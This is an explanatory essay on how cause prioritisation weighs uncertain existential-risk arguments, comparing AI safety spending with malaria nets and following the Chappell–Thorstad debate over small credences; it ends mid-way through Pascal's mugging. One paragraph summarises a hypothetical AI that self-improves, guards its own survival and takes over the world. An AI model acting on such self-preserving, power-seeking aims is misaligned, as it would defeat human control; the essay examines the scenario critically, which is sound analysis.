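# How cause prioritisation handles uncertain arguments for existential risk

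## How causes are ranked, and what makes an argument for a risk weak

Cause prioritisation means comparing broad problems by how much good an extra dollar or hour of work would do for each. Each problem is called a *cause*, and examples include malaria, factory farming and the risks from artificial intelligence (AI). The practice belongs mostly to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Any foundation or government that splits one budget between unlike problems makes the same comparison, though often without writing it down.

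Several of the causes that effective altruists rank highest concern *existential risks*, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. No such catastrophe has ever happened, and it would not have to kill everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes power from humanity and makes the future nearly worthless, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

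Nobody can count past cases of existential catastrophe, so most probabilities in this field are *credences*, which are degrees of belief stated as numbers between 0 and 1. Two people can hold different credences in the same claim without either making an arithmetic error, because they have seen different evidence or weighed it differently.

Effective altruists usually compare a long shot with a safe option by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1 in 10 chance of saving 500 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 50 lives, the same as a grant that is certain to save 50. Philosophers dispute whether this rule should still be followed when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous.

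The enormous stakes usually lie in the future. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger form, on which those effects are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They count everything from about a century ahead as the far future. AI risk can also matter to someone who rejects longtermism, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are already alive, but they would have to calculate how highly it ranks.

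### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few people could say in one step how much good a dollar does against something as broad as AI risk. Effective altruists therefore split the estimate into three factors. *Importance* is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. *Tractability* is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources already in use, and it is larger where others spend less. When the three are multiplied, the units in the middle cancel:

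good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, so solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives. Suppose also that the world spends $50 million a year on it, and that a 10% increase in spending would solve that 1%. An extra $5 million would then save 1,000 lives, at $5,000 each. If another funder doubles the budget to $100 million and the other two factors stay the same, saving each additional life costs $10,000, even though the disease is as deadly as before.

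Greaves and MacAskill rely heavily on neglectedness. They note that the only major foundation with AI as a key focus area was spending under $30 million a year on it in 2020. They are not sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects.

The factors are hard to estimate, and multiplying them also multiplies their errors. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has published scores for causes on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. It warned that some scores "could easily be wrong by a couple of points". freedomandutility (2022), in *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation*, took the warning literally and concluded that factory farming could easily be on a par with AI. Thomas Kwa commented under that post that if the scores are best guesses when they should be expected values,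 they underrate causes that have a small chance of being huge. For a problem with a 99% chance of being size 1 and a 1% chance of being size 1,000, the best guess is 1 but the expected size is about 11.

### Three meanings of "weak argument"

Critics of these rankings often call the arguments behind them weak. This can mean three different things: that the conclusion has a low credence, that the credence would change easily, or that the argument is stated loosely.

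The argument for asteroid risk has a low credence but few other weaknesses. Greaves and MacAskill quote an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. New evidence is unlikely to change this estimate much, because astronomers have searched over 99% of the sky for objects of that size. The claim is also precise about the asteroid's size, the event and the period.

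Such an argument can be used as it stands. Multiplying its low probability by the stakes shows whether reducing the risk is worthwhile. Greaves and MacAskill assume, with much less confidence, that an impact of this size would have a 1% chance of ending humanity and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. They estimate that finding the remaining asteroids would cost no more than $1.2 billion. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, spending that money would save about 0.03 of a life in expectation, which is very poor value. It becomes excellent value when future lives are counted using their main estimate.

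How easily new evidence would change a credence is independent of how high the credence is. For example, one coin has come up heads in half of a million tosses, and another is bent and has never been tossed. For both coins, 0.5 is a reasonable credence that the next toss will be heads. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the credence for the tested coin should stay close to 0.5. For the bent coin, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now have a credence of 11/12, or about 0.92. The bent coin's credence changed much more, even though it started at the same level and the claim was just as precise.

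Estimates of pandemic risk are more like the bent coin. Greaves and MacAskill draw on a 2017 paper that used three methods to estimate the chance of a pandemic causing human extinction within a century. The results ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, a 12,000-fold difference. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method with the highest results as flawed, took the geometric mean of the other two, and arrived at about 1 in 22,000. These choices are defensible, but each affects the estimate, and an arithmetic mean would have been higher. The credence is both low and easily changed, which is common for existential risks and helps explain why people confuse the two faults.

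The ranking of causes can easily change even when the credences behind it stay the same. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* reports an exercise in which the author spread his credence over several ethical theories, then used different methods to turn those credences into a budget. At least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, went to a single cause, which was global health, animal welfare or global catastrophic risks depending on the method. The exercise used one person's inputs and a simplified tool, so the percentages themselves mean little, but the change in the top cause shows how much the ranking depended on the method.

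An easily moved credence may be too low as well as too high, so the fact that it moves easily doesn't show which way to correct it. Kwa raised this objection to freedomandutility, arguing that a critic who wants less confidence in the top causes has to show that the errors lean towards overconfidence. An easily moved credence is, however, a reason to find out more before committing. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this with what they call "meta" options, such as funding research into which interventions work, or investing the money until that is known.

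An argument is loosely stated when its terms lack definitions or its steps have gaps. Greaves and MacAskill tell the story of an AI takeover in a single paragraph. In it, people build a human-level AI, which designs better versions of itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. It seeks resources and guards against threats to its survival, because both help with whatever aims it has. It therefore has an incentive to take over the world, and would probably succeed. It is unclear which tasks "human-level" covers, and whether "quickly" means days or decades. Even if a takeover would serve many aims, it doesn't follow that developers will build a system with such aims and the disposition to act on them. Two readers could each give the story a 5% probability and have different events in mind. The looseness is in this summary, which condenses books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, and a longer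 version can close some of the gaps or expose them.

An argument can also be loosely stated without being weak in other ways. For example, "Mosquitoes carry malaria and nets stop mosquitoes, so nets save lives" leaves out whether people hang the nets, whether the mosquitoes bite at night and whether they have become resistant to the insecticide. But trials have already shown that nets save lives, so filling in these steps would hardly change anyone's credence in the conclusion.

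Much of the dispute over AI risk confuses these faults. A supporter who replies that "even a small chance is worth acting on" has answered the objection about low credence, but not the objection that the probability is assigned to an undefined event.

### What a billion dollars buys

A comparison with the best-evidenced work in global health shows how much a cause's ranking depends on the inputs. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate from GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume that this rate holds however much money is spent, so $1 billion would save 250,000 lives.

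For work to make AI safe, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century that is at least as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They mean both figures as lower bounds. Multiplying them gives a 0.001% (1 in 100,000) chance that the money prevents an existential catastrophe. Of the three factors, the 0.1% is part of importance, and the 1% combines tractability and neglectedness.

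If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving all of them is worth 80,000 expected lives, about a third of the 250,000 the nets would save. To match the nets, the billion dollars would need a 1 in 32,000 chance of averting the catastrophe.

In dollars, the same break-even is $320 billion for cutting existential risk by one percentage point, because that cut is worth 80 million present lives and saving each would cost $4,000. The forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* gives a lower threshold of $234 billion, or about $2,900 per life. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, cutting risk by one percentage point would cost $1 trillion if the rate held.

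Counting future people changes the result completely. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10^24, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing them is worth 10^19 lives, or 40 trillion times what the nets achieve. Their most cautious estimate is 10^14, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. Even on that estimate, the AI grant is worth a billion lives, 4,000 times what the nets achieve. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* shows that, with 10^24 lives at stake, spending $100 matches the nets if it cuts existential risk by only 2.5 × 10^-26.

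The comparison is crude, and its simplifications bias it in different directions. It counts every death as equal, although malaria kills mostly children under five, who lose more years than the average person would in a catastrophe. It assumes that an existential catastrophe kills everyone alive, although one could leave survivors. The global health side includes only the best-evidenced option for helping people soon. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a more speculative project might do more good, and they leave out farmed animals to avoid comparing species.

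### How well the benchmark holds up

GiveWell's figures have changed since 2021. Its guide to the estimates (GiveWell 2021), last updated in November 2025, gives average costs per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 billion | Break-even chance for AI, present people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
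| Preventive malaria medicine | $4,000 | 250,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 222,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 182,000 | 1 in 44,000 |

The last two columns are simple division. The benchmark of 250,000 came from the nets programme, but it is too generous for nets and about right for the four programmes together.

These figures are averages over past grants, and a billion dollars arriving at once would have to fund less cost-effective grants too. GiveWell illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which the first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves them at $8,000 each. GiveWell's actual average is roughly $4,300 per life, based on more than $1.45 billion and an estimated 340,000 lives saved, but that money was spread over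 sixteen years. For the year to January 2026, GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists $427 million directed and about 86,000 lives expected to be saved. That works out to nearly $5,000 per life, which overstates the cost because the count of lives excludes grants whose main purpose wasn't preventing deaths.

A funder has now committed the billion dollars that was hypothetical above. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It expects tens of thousands more children to reach the age of five as a result, and each extra dollar to do less than in recent years. "Tens of thousands" is well short of 250,000. The phrase is imprecise and doesn't give a cost per life, since some of the money pays for things like iron in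 flour, but it is a reason to doubt that the benchmark holds for larger sums. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives another reason. GiveWell compares grants with giving cash to very poor people, and earlier in the year it lowered its minimum from eight times as much good per dollar to six. The weakest grant it will accept now does a quarter less good per dollar, although most of its grants are well above the minimum.

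If a billion dollars spent on nets actually saved 80,000 lives, nets and AI safety would tie, even without counting future people. The two estimates differ only by a factor of three, so errors in the estimate for nets, the better-measured of the two, could close the gap.

### Measured, argued for and guessed

The inputs to this comparison have very different origins.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
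| Cost of saving a life | about $4,000 | Measured, then adjusted by judgement |
| People now alive | 8 billion | Measured |
| Expected future lives | 10^14 to 10^24 | Argued for |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | at least 0.1% | Argued for, with surveys of opinion |
| Share of that risk removed by $1 billion | at least 1% | Guessed |

The top row is less certain than it looks. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for nets as exceptionally strong because of many high-quality studies. But GiveWell also calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough", because they depend on value judgements, such as how to weigh extra income against a death averted, and on guesses about whether a programme will work as well in the field as it did in the study. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said on a podcast that GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life with vitamin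 A at $1,000 to $8,500, depending on the programme. The highest estimate is eight or nine times the lowest, and surveys and follow-up studies can reduce the uncertainty about any one programme.

The bottom row has no such support. Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of what AI safety work achieves, and they cite no study for the 1%. The AI grant would save 8,000 present lives in expectation if the figure were 0.1%, and 800,000 if it were 10%. The nets' 250,000 lies between the two, so for anyone who counts only present people, the ranking depends on the guess. For anyone who accepts 10^24 future lives, the guess hardly matters, because AI would still come first if the share were trillions of times smaller. The ranking then depends on the estimate of future lives, which isn't based on measurement either.

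AI risk is a *speculative cause*, one whose estimated value rests mainly on argument and judgement, while malaria is a *grounded cause*, one whose estimated value rests mainly on data or tested models. The difference is one of degree, as GiveWell's own caveats show. But an expected value calculation treats guessed and measured inputs the same way, so a guess can affect the result as much as a measurement. Anyone ranking causes must therefore decide how much a guess should be allowed to change the ranking.

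## How a small credence in very high stakes can decide a ranking

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that funders should not try to limit the influence of guesses by planning only on the model of the future that seems most likely, because a model that is probably wrong can still contribute most of the expected value. Planning that way would move AI safety down the ranking if the work has only modest value on the most likely model. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, replies that nobody has yet justified even the small credences that Chappell's argument needs. They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a credence such as 1% is reasonable. A simple model of existential risk shows how low the credence must be before the ranking changes.

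### When the argument itself may be wrong

Chappell builds on an older point about tiny probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors calculated that figure on the assumption that their own argument is sound. They may have relied on an inadequate theory, built a poor model or made an arithmetical slip. A reader who wants the probability of the catastrophe has to allow for both possibilities:

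P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report argues that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The flawed case then adds one in a million to the reader's overall probability, while the sound case adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

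The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

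Uncertainty about an argument could also mean that its estimate is too high. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but practically any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. The same correction might move an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. Their point therefore matters for claims that a catastrophe is nearly impossible, but makes little difference to someone who already puts AI risk at 10%. A second, independent argument for safety also shrinks the correction, because both arguments would have to fail.

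The size of the correction depends on P(X | not A), the probability the reader would give X if the argument failed. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* contrasts an election with a lottery. If a forecasting model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and the model turns out to be flawed, the forecast should move back towards 50%. But someone who has misunderstood how a lottery with a billion players works still has no reason to think any one player is more likely to win than another, so each player's chance stays at one in a billion.

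Asteroid risk is closer to the lottery case. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for a large impact in the next century was 1 in 150 million. Suppose an astronomer who found a fault in the sky survey would fall back on 1 in 10 million, based on the annual rate of one in a billion that Ord and colleagues quote. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fault would then raise the estimate by less than 2%. For an AI takeover, there is no agreed rate to fall back on. Someone who rejects an argument about it returns to their *prior*, the credence they held before considering the argument, and priors differ enormously between people.

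### One credible model is enough

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, applies this kind of reasoning to value. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows which model of the future is right, so the expected value of a project is an average over models, weighted by the credence each deserves.
2. At least one model on which the stakes are extremely high deserves a credence of about 1%.
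3. The other models contain no harm large and likely enough to cancel those stakes.
4. The expected stakes are therefore high, however low they are on the models that share the remaining 99%.

Thomas Kwa's example of a problem that is probably size 1 but might be size 1,000 works in the same way. Planning only for the likelier size is an error that Chappell later named the "best model fallacy". If the larger size were 1 million, the expected size would be about 1,001 even with 99.9% credence in the smaller one.

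This argument differs from the older one in its premise about cancelling harms. A probability can't fall below zero, so doubts about a tiny probability push it almost entirely upwards. But value can be negative, so a model on which the project does enormous harm would pull the average down. Chappell allows for this with the proviso "unless one inverts the high stakes". A commenter called TFD pointed out that the harm need not take the same form as the benefit, since many moderate harms can add up to as much. Chappell replied that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is, on its own, a high expected stake, but that other stakes could still outweigh it.

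The 1% credence also needs support. Chappell says people may assign vanishingly low credences where they sincerely think them warranted. He does so himself with "Pascalian muggers", imaginary strangers who promise an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. He thinks the scenarios behind longtermism are far more credible than the mugger's promise. This judgement about the scenarios doesn't follow from the rules of expected value.

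The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *What You Need to Refute Arguments With Astronomical Stakes* that anyone who ignores longtermism needs to be almost certain that it is wrong. He starts from Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10^52 digital minds, gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and supposes that one person's career could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. In expectation, that career would save 800 present lives and add 10^42 future ones. An objection that is merely decent would still leave the expected value enormous. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists needed to be nearly certain that their bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

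But Bentham's Bulldog exempts claims that are "extremely implausible". One of his examples of an argument with huge implications is that converting people saves them from eternal hell. He dismisses it because he finds eternal hell "nuts", although the stakes would be infinite. He therefore judges the claim's plausibility before multiplying probability by stakes, and a critic of longtermism can do the same.

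Chappell's principle of ruling in high stakes applies to many causes besides AI risk. He applies it to Tyler Cowen's case for long-run economic growth and to work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden on disasters that fall short of extinction. Alexandrie and Eden found that, in standard population models, a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion permanently lowers the population. A funder who gives each of these models a 1% credence ends up with several causes whose expected stakes are very high. To rank them, the funder still has to judge how much the stakes and credences differ and what a dollar achieves in each cause.

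### Thorstad's case against the small credence

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that arguments of this kind rely on a credence without new evidence to support it. His main target is the *time of perils* hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He thinks the hypothesis is initially implausible and that the existing arguments for it are too weak to make it much more plausible. If both points are right, credence in the hypothesis should stay close to its low prior.

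Thorstad's "naming game" shows what happens without that discipline. Pascal's Wager tells people to believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any earthly cost. Critics reply that some other god might punish exactly those believers, and naming more gods can't settle the dispute. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. This would make the future terrible, but he would give it a probability below 10^-100. The sensible way to dismiss it is to argue that it is implausible, and he asks for the same kind of argument about the time of perils.

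Thorstad adds that very low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the far future. Countless such claims are incompatible with each other, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1% each. The largest value estimates rely on versions of the time of perils that assume existential risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or even a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

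David Mathers, commenting under Thorstad's post, pointed out that the counting argument is sound for a detailed story, but "risk falls and stays low" covers many detailed stories. He added that longtermists have argued at length that current risk is high, whereas nobody argues for the carols, and that people have a lasting motive to reduce risk because they generally want to avoid dying in a disaster. Mathers was nevertheless "far from sure" that Thorstad was wrong to think the probability could be extremely low. A shared wish for safety is some reason to expect risk to fall, but a much weaker reason to expect it to fall a thousandfold and never rise again.

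Thorstad also warns that each use of the gambit reduces expected value by orders of magnitude. In the billion-dollar comparison with malaria nets, the AI grant did 40 trillion times as much good as the nets on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of future lives. If the case for the grant depends on a claim that deserves only 1% credence, the ratio falls to 400 billion. Six independent claims of that kind reduce it to 40, and a seventh puts the nets ahead. On their most cautious estimate the ratio was 4,000, so two such claims are enough to reverse the ranking. Their figures are expected numbers of lives, so they already allow for some doubts, and discounting for the same doubt twice would be a mistake. Repeated multiplication also produces probabilities so small that some philosophers would ignore them.

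### Whose prior is the default

In the comments under Thorstad's post, Chappell first objected that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had meant to explain how expected value works across several models, using 1% as an illustration for readers who roughly share his priors. He was not trying to persuade anyone who thinks the right figure is negligible.

Chappell also rejects the idea that sceptical priors stand until someone defeats them. He describes demanding extensive argument from only one side as "stacking the deck", and thinks anyone who wants to change someone else's mind should start from neutral ground and supply the argument. He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme. He takes Thorstad to assume that people could not settle other star systems within the next two thousand years, and says he can't imagine being so confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries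 ahead. He finds it plausible that humanity's existence will become stable if it gets through the next few centuries, and thinks Carl Shulman makes a good case for this.

A critic might prefer to assign no probability at all. Chappell thinks that this amounts to giving the possibility zero weight, and that people can often know a positive estimate is better than zero without knowing which positive estimate is best. Anthony DiGiovanni objects to the wider argument on the grounds that some beliefs fit a range of probabilities rather than a single number. The point about zero weight doesn't answer Thorstad's main objection, because assigning a probability below 10^-15 is different from assigning none.

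Thorstad answered that he leaves his credences out of academic papers because the papers don't contain enough argument to justify a particular number. He added that most of his academic readers are even less confident than he is in the claims he criticises. Mathers replied that a critic can keep his own credence private and still tell readers how low theirs must be for the criticism to work.

That omission matters for the paper Chappell originally criticised. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) calls the hypothesis "probably false" in its abstract, and concludes that high risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing risk. Chappell is right that "probably false" isn't enough to support this conclusion, because a hypothesis with a credence of 10% is also probably false. But being less than nearly certain that the hypothesis is false doesn't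 justify giving it a credence of 1%, as Thorstad rightly argues. Neither point settles the dispute, so the useful question is how low the credence must be for the conclusion to hold.

### Why a higher risk does not make reducing it more valuable

Thorstad works with a model that he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on, which gives the future an expected value of

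v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + ... = v(1 − r)/r

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures the present century, worth v, and a chance of each later one, and together these are worth v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + ..., or v/r. The value of the action is therefore

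f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain does not depend on the risk r. When r is higher, a given fractional cut saves the world more often, but the world it saves is likely to end sooner, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds 0.2 points to the chance of a future worth 50v, also a gain of 0.1v. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is less valuable when the risk is high, because each point is worth v/(100r).

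High existential risk can weaken the case for ranking AI safety highly, although it is often given as a reason to do so. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) shows this effect on a published estimate for biological risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1% would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved, using their highest estimates of that risk. Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century from all sources and assumed that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, which ranks the spending below the best global health work, at about $100 by his benchmark.

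Several changes to the model raise the value of a cut, but not enough to support the astronomical figures. In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the 2022 paper, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed. It is worth 4.5v if value grows with the square of that number, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century, a far more ambitious project, is worth only about 0.56v if value doesn't grow.

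### What a fall in risk would be worth

Assuming a time of perils changes the result much more. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in every century after that. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is 10,000 centuries, or a million years, counting the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the gain is now 0.02 × 10,000v, or 200v.

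Someone unsure whether the risk will fall should average the two cases, weighting each by their credence in it. With a 1% credence that it will fall, the cut is worth 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v.

| Credence that risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1v |
| 1 in a million | 0.1002v |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.2v |
| 1% | 2.1v |
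| 10% | 20.1v |
| 100% | 200v |

At a credence of one in a million, the time of perils hypothesis makes almost no difference to the expected value. At 1%, the possibility that it is true accounts for about 95% of the expected value. The possibilities that it is true and that it is false contribute equally at a credence of about 1 in 2,000. Chappell's warning about the best model therefore applies to anyone whose credence is well above 1 in 2,000, and Thorstad's modest result stands for anyone whose credence is well below it.

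These figures assume that the danger ends with this century. If it lasts two centuries, a cut made now is worth 160v, and if it lasts ten, about 27v, according to *High risk, low reward*. If it lasts fifty centuries at a 20% risk per century, humanity would almost certainly not survive to enjoy the safety, and the value falls back to 0.1v, hardly more than if the danger never ended.

Large estimates of the future population depend on this fall in risk more than they appear to. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* discusses Bostrom's calculation, which supposes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^16 future lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million of them. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about 2 in a million per century. Anyone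 who puts today's risk near 20% per century and still counts those lives is assuming that the risk will fall about 100,000-fold.

*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting such a drop in risk. Humanity might become wiser, but those who hope for this say little about how, and Thorstad calculates that unifying the largest nations into a single actor would raise the importance they attach to existential risk at most twentyfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but in the model the danger comes from consumption, while those who think risk is high blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together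 at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason to expect risk to fall, which is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of one agent able to manage the other risks. He says the question is too large for one article. The omission is serious for AI risk, because many people who fear a takeover also expect a successful AI transition to change what humanity can control. If they are right, the same development brings both the danger and the safety. Thorstad's objections to the other three reasons lower the credence that risk will fall, but they don't show that it is below 1 in 2,000.

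### A risk that falls slowly

The time of perils hypothesis requires extinction risk to fall steeply, and a commenter called tobycrisford tried to use this to argue against Chappell under his post. He imagined a believer who gives the hypothesis a probability of 10% and a sceptic who gives it 10^-20. The sceptic sounds wildly overconfident. But if both must estimate the risk of extinction in the 50th century, supposing humanity survives that long, the sceptic can say 1 in 1,000, while the believer has to give a tiny figure. Chappell suggested that the believer could also say 1 in 1,000 and have the risk halve each century afterwards. In reply, tobycrisford said that the believer would then be claiming a risk of about 10^-18 by the 100th century, which sounds just as overconfident.

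He then withdrew the objection. The risk could fall more slowly than by half each century, as 1/N, where N is the number of centuries survived. Few people would call that overconfident, since surviving for N centuries is evidence that the risk per century is low. The chance of lasting N centuries then also shrinks as 1/N, and the chance of dying out in the Nth century as 1/N^2. If a future that ends in century N has a value proportional to N, each possible ending contributes about 1/N to the expected value. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit, so the expected value of the future is infinite.

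That sum grows so slowly, however, that the retraction changes less than it seems to. If the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is 4/(n + 4). The total expected value is then about 31v over the next million years and 58v over the next billion. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth increases these totals by 2.5%, so it is worth 0.8v or 1.5v. For the cut to be worth hundreds of v on such timescales, the centuries must also become more valuable. If the nth century is worth n times v, the same cut is worth about 1,000v over a million years.

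It also matters why the expected risk falls. Suppose someone is sure that the risk is the same in every century but treats every level from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The probability they assign to extinction in the Nth century, given survival until then, also falls roughly as 1/N, because long survival would suggest that the risk had been low all along. But cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v at every level of risk, and therefore on average. The very long futures all occur in worlds where the risk was always low. To value risk reduction highly, someone needs some credence that the risk is high now and would be lower later. Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk doesn't include any such credence.

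### Where the two rankings differ

Chappell offers his 1% credence in the time of perils as an illustration, and Thorstad declines to give a figure. Neither that 1% nor the table's one in a million is a considered estimate, but the two are far enough apart to show when the disagreement would change what a funder does.

The same model applies to Greaves and MacAskill's example, in which $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They assume that Earth can support 10 billion lives per century. If the total risk stays at 20% per century, the future that the grant might save is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The grant is then worth 500,000 lives in expectation, compared with the 250,000 that the nets save. If the risk instead falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, the grant is worth a billion lives.

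The table varies the guess that the money would remove 1% of AI risk.

| Share of AI risk removed by $1 billion | Lives saved under constant risk | Lives saved with 1% credence in the fall | Credence in the fall at which AI overtakes nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 | 10.5 million | AI is ahead at any credence |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 1.05 million | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 105,000 | about 2.5%, or 1 in 41 |

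If the money removes 1% of the risk, AI ranks first at both credences, but at one in a million it leads by only a factor of two, which is well within the error of the inputs. If the money removes 0.01%, nets rank first at both. The rankings differ in the middle row, where a funder with a 1% credence in the fall should prefer AI by about four to one, and a funder at one in a million should prefer nets by five to one. A funder could easily be wrong about which row applies.

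The thresholds also depend on how safe the later centuries are. If risk fell to 1 in 10 million per century, humanity could expect to last about a billion years, and the threshold in the middle row would drop from 1 in 500 to 1 in 500,000. Assuming a safer and longer future always lowers the threshold, but that assumption also deserves less credence. It strengthens the case for AI safety only if the credence shrinks more slowly than the stakes grow. A billion-year future has a thousand times the stakes of a million-year one, so someone who gives the million-year future a 1% chance would get a higher expected value from the billion-year future only if they gave it more than 1 in 100,000. Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog think credences fall more slowly than this as the stakes rise, at least for futures that seem credible at all. Thorstad thinks each added claim about how safe, long or populous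 the future will be needs its own evidence.

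## Very small probabilities and the limits of expected value

Chappell and Thorstad disagree about how small some probabilities are, but both multiply them by the stakes. Other philosophers think this multiplication leads to wrong conclusions once a probability is small enough. Their standard example is Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom set out as a dialogue in 2009.

A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that he will keep the promise. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the exchange exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can now expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics.

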